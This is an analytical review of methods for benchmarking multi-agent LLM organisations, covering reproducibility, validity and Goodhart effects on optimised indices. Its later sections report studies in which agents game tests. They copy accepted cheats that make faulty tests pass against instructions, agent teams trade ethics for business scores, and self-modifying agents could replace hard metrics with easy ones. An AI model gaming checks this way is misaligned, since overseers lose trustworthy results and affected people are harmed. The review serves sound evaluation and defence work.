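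Changing the judge can make results incomparable in the same way. Dochkina used GPT-4o to grade the first two of three series of experiments and GPT-5.4 to grade the third. This doesn't affect comparisons within a series, and Dochkina warns about comparisons between series. Yet one of the main conclusions, that quality holds steady from 4 to 256 agents, combines scores from both judges. With 64 agents on GPT-4.1 mini, quality was 0.949 in the second series and 0.964 in the third. The agents' freedom to choose roles also changed, so it is unclear whether the agents improved or the new judge was more generous. The statistical test behind the conclusion (p = 0.61) covers only the third series, from 64 agents upwards.

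Evaluators can measure the effect of such changes if they plan for them. When they replace a judge, they can have the old and new judges grade the same stored outputs from every organisation and publish the difference in each organisation's scores. When a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, evaluators can run all the organisations on both the old model and its replacement while both are available. Withdrawal is not a problem for models with downloadable weights, although the software that runs them still has to stay the same.

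### What another laboratory needs for a rerun

Dochkina kept the prompts, configuration files and logs, but identifies the versions of the models only by the time of each run. If a provider does not publish when it updated a model, a timestamp cannot establish which version answered. IMACS names exact versions, records failed connections separately from wrong answers and generates its main results table directly from the stored records. Ma and colleagues' MAESTRO exports the trace of each run in a common format for different frameworks, with delays, costs and failures. A benchmark of organisations needs all of this, and some further records:

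| What to record and release | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, serving software, temperature and seed | Distinguish a model update from a change in the organisation |
| Prompts, tools, code and framework version, including default settings | Run the same organisation |
| The list of tasks and the rule for choosing them | Check for a convenient selection |
| Every message and tool result, with its time | Find where two runs diverged |
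| Retries, rate-limit errors and timeouts | Separate failures of the service from failures of the team |
| Final outputs, and the judge's version and prompt | Grade the same work with another judge |
| Every component measure for every task and repeat | Calculate paired tests, rank intervals and other indices |

The traces are useful even without a rerun. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) compares repeated runs step by step to find where they diverge, using only records the system already produces. For a team, this can show whether the variation starts with the coordinator's plan or with one worker's search. The per-task results take up little space and matter most for the ranking. If only averages are reported, as in Kim and colleagues' 20-task benchmarks, readers cannot tell whether two organisations solved the same ten tasks or ten different ones, so they cannot run the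 more sensitive paired test.

Releasing all of a benchmark's materials makes it hard to keep the tasks out of future training data. The maintainers can publish the code, settings and per-task scores immediately, using anonymous task numbers, and withhold the tasks and transcripts until they retire that edition of the benchmark. In the meantime, an independent laboratory with access to the private records could repeat a sample of the runs.

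## What a high score does and does not show

Suppose the hypothetical company repeats its comparison many times and the pipeline keeps scoring higher than the centralised team, at about 0.69 to 0.635. The company could draw at least four conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Usual name | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline's rules caused the gain | Internal validity | A comparison in which only those rules differ, and a test of whether removing them removes the gain |
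| The index measures good organisation | Construct validity | A definition of good organisation, an index that covers it, and checks that nothing else, such as the format of the answers, drives the score |
| The pipeline would also win on other tasks and with other models | External validity | Repeats with tasks and models that played no part in the original comparison |
| The pipeline will do better in the company's daily work | Predictive validity | A prediction made in advance, results from actual use, and a simple rule to compare the prediction with |

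Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A buyer may find that a product keeps its lead in daily use without knowing whether the lead comes from the organisation or from better prompts. A researcher may prove that a rule raises the index even though the index rewards the wrong thing. Such errors can be large. Kim and colleagues cite the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025), which addresses flaws that can misstate an agent's performance by 100% in relative terms.

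### Predicting success and picking a winner

Kim and colleagues tested how well their regression equation predicts success rates from the model's capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and five measured properties of each organisation, such as its overhead. They split their 260 configurations into five parts and predicted each part with the equation fitted to the other four. The equation explained about 37% of the variance in success rates, but they report that it identified the best organisation for 87% of held-out configurations.

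Both figures can be true, because picking a winner depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose the equation underestimates how hard a set of tasks is, and predicts success rates of 0.60 for a team and 0.50 for a single agent when the true rates are 0.30 and 0.20. Each prediction is 30 percentage points too high, but the team is still the right choice.

The opposite can happen. Kim and colleagues also applied the equation to the three newer models they had tested on web browsing (BrowseComp-Plus). Because these models have equal capability scores, its predictions were the same for all three.

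| Organisation | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.521 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Independent | 0.413 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Centralised | 0.480 | **0.48** | 0.44 | **0.48** |
| Decentralised | 0.496 | **0.48** | **0.50** | 0.40 |
| Hybrid | **0.560** | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The equation's average error was only 7.7 points, but it wrongly favoured the hybrid team every time. With GPT-5.2, a user who followed it would have got worse results than with a single agent.

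Kim and colleagues compare the 87% with choosing at random (20%) and with a rule that uses only the model's capability (54%). A harder test would be to compare it with a rule that picks, for each benchmark, the organisation that did best on average with the other models. On BrowseComp-Plus that was the decentralised team, which was best or joint best for two of the three newer models. Kim and colleagues do not report how often this rule would have been right across all six benchmarks, but it would sometimes have been wrong. On their two 20-task benchmarks, always choosing the single agent would have given the best or joint-best score in only eight of 18 cases, although with so few tasks some of the winners are due to chance.

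The equation should be compared with the usual winner because the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. The equation has no term for the name of a benchmark, but each benchmark has a different number of tools, so the number of tools identifies it. Kim and colleagues also ran a stricter test that left out a whole benchmark. They concluded that success rates are hard to predict across different kinds of task, but they do not report how often the equation picked the right organisation. The 87% is therefore little evidence of how well the equation would work on tasks outside the six benchmarks.

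The equation also provides little evidence about why some organisations do better. A version with four parameters, covering capability, tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0% of the variance on held-out data, compared with 37.3% for the full version with 20. The full version also had the highest AIC of the four versions that Kim and colleagues tried, although they describe it as the best by that measure. AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better.

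Kim and colleagues also propose a simpler rule, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule held in 15 of 16 cases on the two later benchmarks. But this test compares the single agent with the highest-scoring of four teams, and a user has to choose a team in advance. If the user had chosen the centralised team, the rule would have been right in 12 of the 16 cases.

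### Conflicting results on hierarchy

Comparing studies of the same question can help show whether a result holds elsewhere. Three recent studies seem to have conflicting results about hierarchy.

*OrgAgent* compares a hierarchy of agents with a flat team and a single agent. In the hierarchy, three managers plan the work and decide how many agents to involve. A drafter then writes an answer, a reviewer may check it, a specialist may help, and two more agents finalise the answer and check its format. The flat team has almost the same agents, but they work as peers for up to three rounds. On three sets of reading and reasoning questions, each tried with three models, the hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of nine comparisons and the single agent in all nine.

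In Dochkina's experiments, a fixed order of work did better than a coordinator that assigned roles. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) found no form that was best for every model. The study turned seven historical political institutions into agent organisations and ran them all on the same software. Three are pipelines, in which each agent passes its work forward and nobody can reject it. The Tang-dynasty China version has one gate, an agent that can send a plan back for revision, and the US version has five. The Edo-period Japan version splits the work among four agents in parallel, and the Athenian version has seven voters. The study scored the organisations on PinchBench, which has 23 short tasks that use tools, and ClaweBench, which has 104 longer ones. Each score is a percentage from a single run through the benchmark.

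| Institution | PinchBench: MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClaweBench: MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin-Han (pipeline) | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | **49.8** | 55.0 | **25.4** |
| Soviet (pipeline) | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 47.1 | **55.5** | 23.6 |
| Mongol (pipeline) | 59.3 | **67.3** | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
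| Tang (one gate) | **88.2** | 21.6 | 27.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| US (five gates) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
| Edo (parallel) | 83.7 | 12.3 | **87.7** | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| Athens (voting) | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

Fei and colleagues conclude that rankings do not carry over, and that the top institution differs for every combination of model and benchmark. This fits PinchBench, where Kendall's τ between two models' rankings ranges from −0.43 to 0.24. It fits ClaweBench much less well. There, the seven institutions rank in the same order with MiniMax and Gemini apart from one tie, Qin-Han came first with both, and a pipeline came first with all three models. The differences on ClaweBench are small, but such similar orders would rarely arise by chance.

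Much of the disorder in the PinchBench results comes from the models. With Kimi, every arrangement except the Mongol one scored zero on at least 16 of the 23 tasks, although Kimi had the highest average of the three models on the harder benchmark. These zeros seem to reflect trouble with the format of the tasks or the tools more than the quality of the institutions. The Tang gate also worked very differently across models. With MiniMax, runs took about six steps, while with Kimi the gate rejected plans up to 15 times in a row and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit. The software has an optional guard that forces approval after a set number of rejections, so a lower limit on rejections could have changed Tang's score without changing who reviews whom.

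The size of a gap also depends on the baseline. Fei and colleagues report that the best and worst institutions differed by more than 57 points within a single model. With MiniMax, that gap counts the single agent as the worst institution, and excluding the single agent reduces it to 45 points. The single agent also used far less computation, about 9,000 tokens per task compared with 92,000 for Tang. OrgAgent's hierarchy used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team, but 4 to 22 times as many as the single agent. Neither study shows how a single agent would have done with a vote over several answers.

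Much of the remaining conflict arises because the studies use the word "hierarchy" differently. Dochkina's coordinator assigned roles, and the workers then worked in parallel. OrgAgent's managers also plan first, but the agents below them work on the same answer in turn, each reading the previous agent's output. OrgAgent's hierarchy therefore resembles the sequential protocol that beat Dochkina's coordinator. Fei and colleagues' pipelines represent centralised states, but as programs they are also chains of agents that build on earlier work. All three studies are therefore compatible with the idea that agents benefit from reading finished work in a fixed order. None of them tested this feature separately, and some results don't fit the idea. The parallel Edo form did best on PinchBench with Gemini. In OrgAgent, the flat team beat the hierarchy with two of the three models on MuSR, a set of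 questions about long stories, by 69.0 to 59.5 with GPT-OSS-120B and by 37.4 to 34.0 with Llama 3.1 8B.

OrgAgent's largest gains may have little to do with hierarchy. They came on SQuAD 2.0, where agents answer questions about a passage, some of which have no answer in it. With GPT-5 mini, the hierarchy scored 63.4 and the flat team 28.8. On the unanswerable questions, the single agent never declined to answer, the flat team declined at most 3% of the time, and the hierarchy declined 19% to 37% of the time. If a third of the questions were unanswerable, as in the full dataset, this difference would explain between a fifth and two-fifths of the hierarchy's lead over the flat team.

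The scoring formula may explain more of it. The F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so it penalises wordy answers. If the correct answer is two words long and an agent gives it within a ten-word sentence, precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and

F1 = 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33.

An organisation that ends with an agent responsible for the required format could score much higher here without understanding the passage any better. Heavy computation is a less likely explanation, because the version of the hierarchy that used the least, under 1,600 tokens per question, did nearly as well as the others. A simple check would be to tell a single agent to give short answers and to say when a question has no answer.

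### Liu's simulation and real runs

A simulation can also predict which organisation will do best, but the prediction depends on the simulation's assumptions. Liu argues, partly from a simulation, that agents do better when they share a workspace or adapt their structure to the task than when they imitate human teams. The runs with real models partly support this, because the adaptive organisation was the most efficient of the three teams. But the single agent beat all three teams in these runs, though not in the simulation.

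The likeliest reason is how often the single agent succeeded. It failed most tasks in the simulation but none of the runs with commercial models, where a team therefore had no failures to prevent. A rough calculation from Liu's averages shows how far success would have to fall to change the result. With quality and cost unchanged, the single agent and the adaptive organisation would tie if the single agent's success rate fell to the ratio of their efficiency scores,

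53.57 / 81.44 = 66%,

while the adaptive organisation still succeeded every time. The real runs therefore don't refute the simulation for harder tasks, but they don't confirm it either. Confirmation would need real tasks on which a single agent often fails.

Every handoff between agents raises Liu's contextual transaction cost, even if no information is lost. A single agent has no handoffs, so part of its advantage on the index follows from how that cost is defined. To show that handoffs are harmful, a researcher would have to link them to something outside the formula, such as errors in the final work or the time people spend correcting it.

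### Higher business scores, lower ethics scores

An effectiveness index can rise while the agents' behaviour gets worse. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents in 12 scenarios where business goals conflict with ethics, and scored business goals and ethics separately.

In ten of the scenarios, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client. Each draws on an enforcement case by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and points out that its most profitable customers include poorer households and minority communities who often refinance or pay late fees. In the organisation, managers, specialists and interns email one another, and one agent writes the final proposal. The single agent receives the list of roles and simulates a discussion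 among them, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference between it and the organisation.

In the other two scenarios, a project manager and several coders build software. In one, the software recommends news articles from a collection in which misinformation attracts more views. In the other, it decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge. Programs scored the software, and seven judge models scored the proposals using a business rubric and an ethics rubric adapted from the constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

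The table gives the organisation's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy scenario 15 times and each software scenario 50 times.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
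| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisation did better on business and worse on ethics in all three settings. An index of business results alone would have ranked it first each time. Adding ethics with a small weight would not have changed this. If ethics has weight w and business has the rest, the organisation ranks first in the consultancy as long as

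0.550(1 − w) > 0.483w,

which holds for any w below 53%. The corresponding limits are 38% for the news task and 51% for sepsis.

Single agents refused more often than organisations, and refusals earned high ethics scores, but this explains only part of the gap. In the consultancy, excluding refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, which is still very large (1.59 standard deviations). People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them also scored single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The judge models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so they overstated the gap by about a quarter. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how well human raters would agree with one another.

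The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. First, when a manager divides up a task, each agent sees only its own part and may overlook a constraint on the whole. In one news run, an agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were likely to be misinformation. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, which drew 4.1 million views. For the matching single agent, the figures were 20% and 2.7 million. Second, agents that objected were easy to bypass. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

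Changing the form of the organisation made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, arranged in a hierarchy, around a hub, as a flat group or at random. They also varied the roles, the contacts and the share of agents told to ignore ethics. Hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. A larger share of agents without the harmful instructions raised ethics scores and lowered business scores.

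The results do not show that every team behaves worse than a single agent. With GPT-4.1, ethics scores were low for both. For Claude Sonnet 4, the paper's main text describes gaps as large as those for Opus 4.1, but its appendix describes similar business scores. The software tasks force a trade-off, because no solution can fully meet both goals. In the sepsis task, organisations tried a wider range of methods, so some of their lower ethics scores may come from a more thorough search for savings. That would still be a reason to measure ethics separately, because an index based only on savings would give a higher score to the search that missed more cases of sepsis.

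### How rankings age

Newer models can raise all scores and also change how organisations compare. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 cut the organisation's business lead from 0.55 to 0.06 and nearly closed the ethics gap. The same happened with sepsis treatment. In the news task, the newer model made single agents and organisations about equally more cautious, so the gap between them remained. In two of the three settings, someone who chose an organisation for its business results with Opus 4.1 would have had little reason to keep it after the upgrade.

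Rankings can also move in favour of teams. The next table compares Kim and colleagues' original nine models on BrowseComp-Plus with the average of the three newer ones.

| Organisation | Nine original models | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.318 | 0.383 |
| Independent | about 0.21 | 0.370 |
| Centralised | 0.319 | 0.467 |
| Decentralised | 0.347 | 0.460 |

The centralised team was level with the single agent on the original models and about 22% ahead on the newer ones. Independent agents went from far behind the single agent to nearly level with it. Three models are a small sample, and the centralised team's lead over the decentralised one is too small to be meaningful. Still, a user who had ruled out centralised teams for web research because of the original results would have missed a substantial gain.

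Improvements in models affect the comparison between a team and a single agent in at least two ways. As a single agent gets better at a set of tasks, it leaves fewer failures for a team to prevent. But a better model may also write clearer instructions, follow them more closely and make better use of what other agents send. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails or to format them correctly, and its organisations frequently did worse than a single agent on business goals. A later model that handled email reliably could do better in the same organisation. The value of Tang's gate likewise depended on whether the model could write a plan that the gate would accept.

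The newest comparisons suggest that teams are still useful, but increasingly on harder tasks. In Vals AI's web development benchmark, a single agent already passed most of the tests, and a team had no clear advantage. On Lattimer and colleagues' research-level mathematics problems, the best organisation solved more than twice as many as independent agents did. The two comparisons used different tasks and organisations, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the pattern of teams helping most where one agent often fails.

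When a new model comes out, the evaluator can rerun a few organisations and the single-agent baseline on part of the suite before repeating the whole benchmark. If the gaps between their scores changed a lot, that would mean the old ranking no longer applies. If the gaps stay about the same, that is evidence of external validity that repeated runs of the old model could not provide.

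## What happens when the index is optimised

Once a benchmark publishes an index, developers will change their organisations to raise it. Some changes will improve the agents' work, and others will raise only the number. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

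- Regressional: the measure differs from the goal by some error, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest error.
- Extremal: the measure and the goal go together in the usual range but separate at extreme values.
- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal.
- Adversarial: someone deliberately games the measure.

### Twenty equal organisations

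Suppose a developer tests 20 organisations on 50 tasks each, and all of them truly succeed half the time. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed values lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best organisation will score about

50 + 1.87 × 7.1 = 63%.

On new tasks, the winner would fall back to 50% on average. This drop is the regressional form, and it grows with more attempts and shrinks with more tasks. The table shows the expected score of the best organisation when all are equally good.

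| Organisations tried | 50 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |

The effect is smaller when all the organisations face the same tasks, because an easy or hard suite raises or lowers all their scores together. If differences in task difficulty account for half the variance, the best of 20 scores about 9 points above the average instead of 13.

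*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form is the easiest to correct, using Bayes' rule. If true success rates vary between organisations with a standard deviation of 5 points, the developer should multiply the winner's lead over the average by 5² / (5² + 7.1²), which is about a third. A score of 63% in a field that averages 50% then implies a true rate of about 54%. The winner is still the best choice, but its score overstates its true rate.

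How much harm optimising an index does depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, optimising the measure does little harm. If very large errors are common enough, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores. A benchmark could have errors like this if most scores are off by a few points but one organisation finds a fault in the test program and scores 100% with almost no work.

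### A team that does nothing

Using fewer tokens usually means wasting less, but using none means doing no work. This is the extremal form, and Dochkina's Balance Index may be open to it. A team that stops immediately takes no time, uses no tokens and breaks no rules. If the normalised terms give full marks for this, the team earns the full weights for time, cost and risk:

0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55,

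which is above the best value that Dochkina reports, 0.510. The result depends on the normalisation, which the paper does not specify. Quality and mission relevance cannot fall below 0.25 on the judge's scale, so if they enter the index unchanged, the idle team scores 0.66. If the risk term instead counts missing work as a complete failure, it scores 0.40 plus whatever it gets for quality and relevance.

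The hypothetical company's index, which gives quality a weight of 0.6, does better. An idle team would score 0.40 on it, well below the real teams' 0.635 and 0.69. But giving up could still raise a team's score on individual tasks. In the program repair, the centralised team got 0.14 for its unused tokens and time, so it had to pass more than (0.40 − 0.14) / 0.6 = 43% of the checks to outscore a team that never started. If the company optimised this index for long enough, it could produce a team that abandons difficult repairs.

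### False causes and deliberate gaming

*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of the causal form in its analysis of 28,568 agent workflows for solving puzzles. In held-out test data, workflows with longer prompts than the median tended to score higher, by a median of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cadet and colleagues do not claim that length itself helps. Longer prompts probably contain more specific instructions, so a developer who padded short prompts with irrelevant text would gain nothing. The same applies to any process measure, such as the number of messages, that a designer adds to an index because successful teams happen to score well on it.

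The adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires agents or developers who can exploit the scoring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not cover it, because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough, but warned that later models might be. Current coding agents are powerful enough to write a program that recognises a test and returns the answer the test expects.

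### Searching for a better organisation

Researchers optimise an index whenever they try several prompts, team sizes or communication links and publish the best result. Each attempt, reported or not, counts towards the first column of the table above.

Programs can make far more attempts. ADAS evolves the code of agents, AFlow searches through workflows, and GPTSwarm adjusts the probability of each link between agents. Cadet and colleagues used AFlow with six building blocks, including debate and a shared document. In each of a search's 20 rounds, the program picked one of the four best workflows so far, a language model edited that workflow's code and prompts, and the new version attempted 20 puzzles. If 20 workflows all had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best would score about 71% on 20 puzzles. The real inflation would be smaller, since all the workflows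 in a search attempted the same puzzles.

Search programs usually discard more than 95% of the workflows they test, so readers see only the winner. Cadet and colleagues kept every workflow and looked for features associated with success. This analysis had two risks of leakage. Workflows in one search descend from each other, so a random split would have put near-copies in both the training and the test data. The round number could also have indicated how good a workflow was likely to be. They therefore put each search entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, and removed the round numbers. In the test searches, workflows with a shared document did better than those without one, by a median of 0.135. The optimiser chose which workflows to build, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

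The best protection against lucky winners is to test them on tasks not used in the search. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) notes that some recent studies search and report results on the same benchmark, which makes overfitting hard to tell from real improvement. The studies that search and report on separate tasks have mixed results.

*ABSTRAL* (Song, Yue and Pang, 2026) used a language model to redesign a team of agents over 24 rounds, testing it on batches of 20 banking tasks. The best team, an ensemble of six agents, passed 70% of the validation tasks and 66% of 94 tasks that the search had not used. The 4-point drop is well within the noise. The gain from the search is less certain, because a second run peaked at 65%, and the single agent that Song and colleagues ran themselves passed 50% of the validation tasks but was not tested on the other 94.

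In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) optimised the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around a fixed model) and found no gain on unseen tasks. Their experiments used single agents, but the search methods for teams work in much the same way. Each score is an average over three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Tasks used for the final score | Original harness | Optimised harness |
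|---|---|---|
| The same 89 tasks as the search | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| 34 tasks not used in the search | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe this as severe overfitting, but the gain on the search tasks was only 2.1 points, and 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of that size. A more damaging result is that the search did no better than repeated attempts with the original harness. Five independent attempts with that harness solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, while the five attempts made during the search solved 79.0%.

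Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph*. They kept the roles, communication links, tools and budget of a centralised team fixed, and let a program change the rules for individual agents, handovers and the group. The table shows scores on test tasks from the same four benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used for their main comparison.

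| Centralised team | Finance Agent | BrowseComp-Plus | PlanCraft | Workbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 40.0 | 20.0 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| After AFlow | 42.2 | 22.7 | 56.3 | 39.8 |
| After Lin and colleagues' method | 52.0 | 29.3 | 60.9 | 48.2 |

The gains of 8 to 13 points carried over to new tasks, so optimisation need not cause overfitting. But gains this large would make it misleading to compare a tuned organisation with an untuned one. On Workbench, the single agent, the centralised team and the decentralised team in Kim and colleagues' study were all within about 4 points of each other, so a developer who optimised only one of them could easily have made it score highest.

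### Organisations that change as they work

Some systems keep optimising after the developer has finished. IMACS, the system in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, includes a router that chooses one of six procedures for each task, such as voting or debate. It describes the task with a few simple features, such as its length and whether it contains code. It then predicts the reward for each procedure, adds a bonus for those it has tried less often on similar tasks, and picks the highest total. The reward is

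r = q − λc,

where q is quality, c is the number of model calls relative to debate (the most expensive procedure), and λ is usually 0.3. Voting uses a third as many calls as debate, so it loses 0.1 where debate loses 0.3. Debate therefore has to beat voting by more than 0.2 on quality to earn a higher reward.

In a simulation of 400 tasks, the router's average reward was 0.708, compared with 0.669 for the best single procedure and 0.754 for always choosing the right procedure. The researchers set the quality of each procedure themselves, based on trends in published work, so the simulation shows that the router can learn such a pattern, but not that real tasks follow one. In two short tests with real models, the router mostly settled on one procedure with a low penalty. In the longer test, which had 20 tasks, the average score was 0.86 and the average reward was 0.76, a difference of exactly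 the 0.10 penalty for voting.

The quality of the router's choices depends on the quality of its reward. In normal use, an evaluator agent supplies q, so the router would come to favour any procedure that this agent consistently overrates. The cost term counts calls instead of tokens, so it would not penalise a procedure whose calls became longer. The fixed menu limits these problems, because the router can choose only among six known procedures and cannot create an organisation that exploits the evaluator.

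LAMAS, the architecture by Dellen and colleagues, allows much larger changes. It monitors performance indicators in a running organisation, and trigger rules determine when the agents should act. The agents can then change their environment or the organisation itself, including its rules and interaction protocols. Before they make a change, a simulator predicts how it would affect the indicators. Dellen and colleagues describe the design but report no experiments, so we don't know how well it would work.

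The agents in LAMAS can also change the performance indicators. This could be useful if an indicator no longer suits the work, but it also lets the agents raise their score by replacing a demanding indicator with an easy one. Dochkina proposes a division of authority that would prevent this. People alone would set an organisation's mission and values. The system could propose changes to its metrics, but people would have to approve them. It could change its coordination protocols freely. Dochkina has not tested this scheme, and it would slow down a system that often needs new indicators.

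### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also exploit the scoring without any developer intending it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether this cheating spreads between agents, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

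When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, where they could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The two groups could have differed in other ways, such as the problems they worked on, so Vaid also planted cheats in otherwise identical records. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

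Part of the difference between teams and single agents came from their instructions rather than the organisation, which comparing only the original versions would not have revealed. In the teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any code to read. Their instructions contained a sentence that the single agents had not received, saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave single agents this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team's instructions, 4 of 68 did.

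Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

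The networks also differed in how their agents were linked. Cheating reached 34% of agents where the links were random and 26% where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect this difference. Agents in one network influence each other, so the sample for this comparison is 12 networks, not thousands of independent agents.

For a benchmark of organisations, the danger is that faulty tests will favour teams that share their work. Suppose 10% of a suite's tasks have a faulty test and two organisations each solve 60% of the others. In one, agents work alone and cheat on 7% of the faulty tasks. In the other, they see accepted cheats and copy them 94% of the time. Their scores are

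0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 7 = 54.7% and 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 94 = 63.4%.

The second organisation leads by almost 9 points without doing any more real work. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that an agent has already cheated on every faulty task before the others start.

The size of this bias would also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the models may rank differently in other settings.

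A reviewer does not necessarily stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed visible, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it then cheated. The timing of warnings also mattered. When the shared record had no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 of 84. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Two organisations with the same communication links could therefore behave very differently if one hides rejected work or delivers warnings earlier.

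Cheating can also carry over from one task to the next. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A benchmark can avoid most of this carry-over by starting each scenario with fresh agents, but if the organisation relies on long-term memory, this removes part of what the benchmark is testing.

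Vaid's tasks were all programming problems that no honest agent could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The percentages therefore do not predict how often agents would cheat in an ordinary suite.

### Defences and what they cost

Keeping some tasks away from the optimiser is the most direct defence. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) uses one set of tasks for practice, another to decide whether to accept a change, and a third only for the final score. The extra check can take little compute. In Lin and colleagues' method, testing each change on separate validation tasks improved the final result, and skipping this step would have saved only 1.7% of the model calls. The main drawback is that each set is smaller. Wang, Zhu and colleagues started with 89 tasks and had only 34 left for the final test.

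A developer who uses validation tasks to choose a design also has to accept reporting a lower score than the best one seen during the search. During the search in *MemoHarness* (2026), one version of the harness reached 100% on a set of programming problems, but the final score was lower because the researchers selected the final version by validation. Publishing the 100% would have brought back the problem of reporting the luckiest of many versions.

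Even hidden tasks lose their value if developers can submit as often as they like, because they can use each score to decide which changes to keep. Limiting submissions reduces this problem. With 50 tasks, going from 100 submissions to 5 reduces the top submission's expected lead due to luck from 18 points to 8. Using 500 tasks would reduce it to 6 points even with 100 submissions, but each submission would cost ten times as much. Developers can easily evade a limit by registering under several names, and it also slows down honest developers. Replacing the tasks regularly is harder to evade, but it means rerunning the old organisations each time.

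Hidden tests help prevent cheating as well as overfitting, because an agent can hardly write code for a particular test without knowing what the test contains. Vaid recommends that a system label code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. The hidden tests still have to be correct, because a faulty one would penalise honest work.

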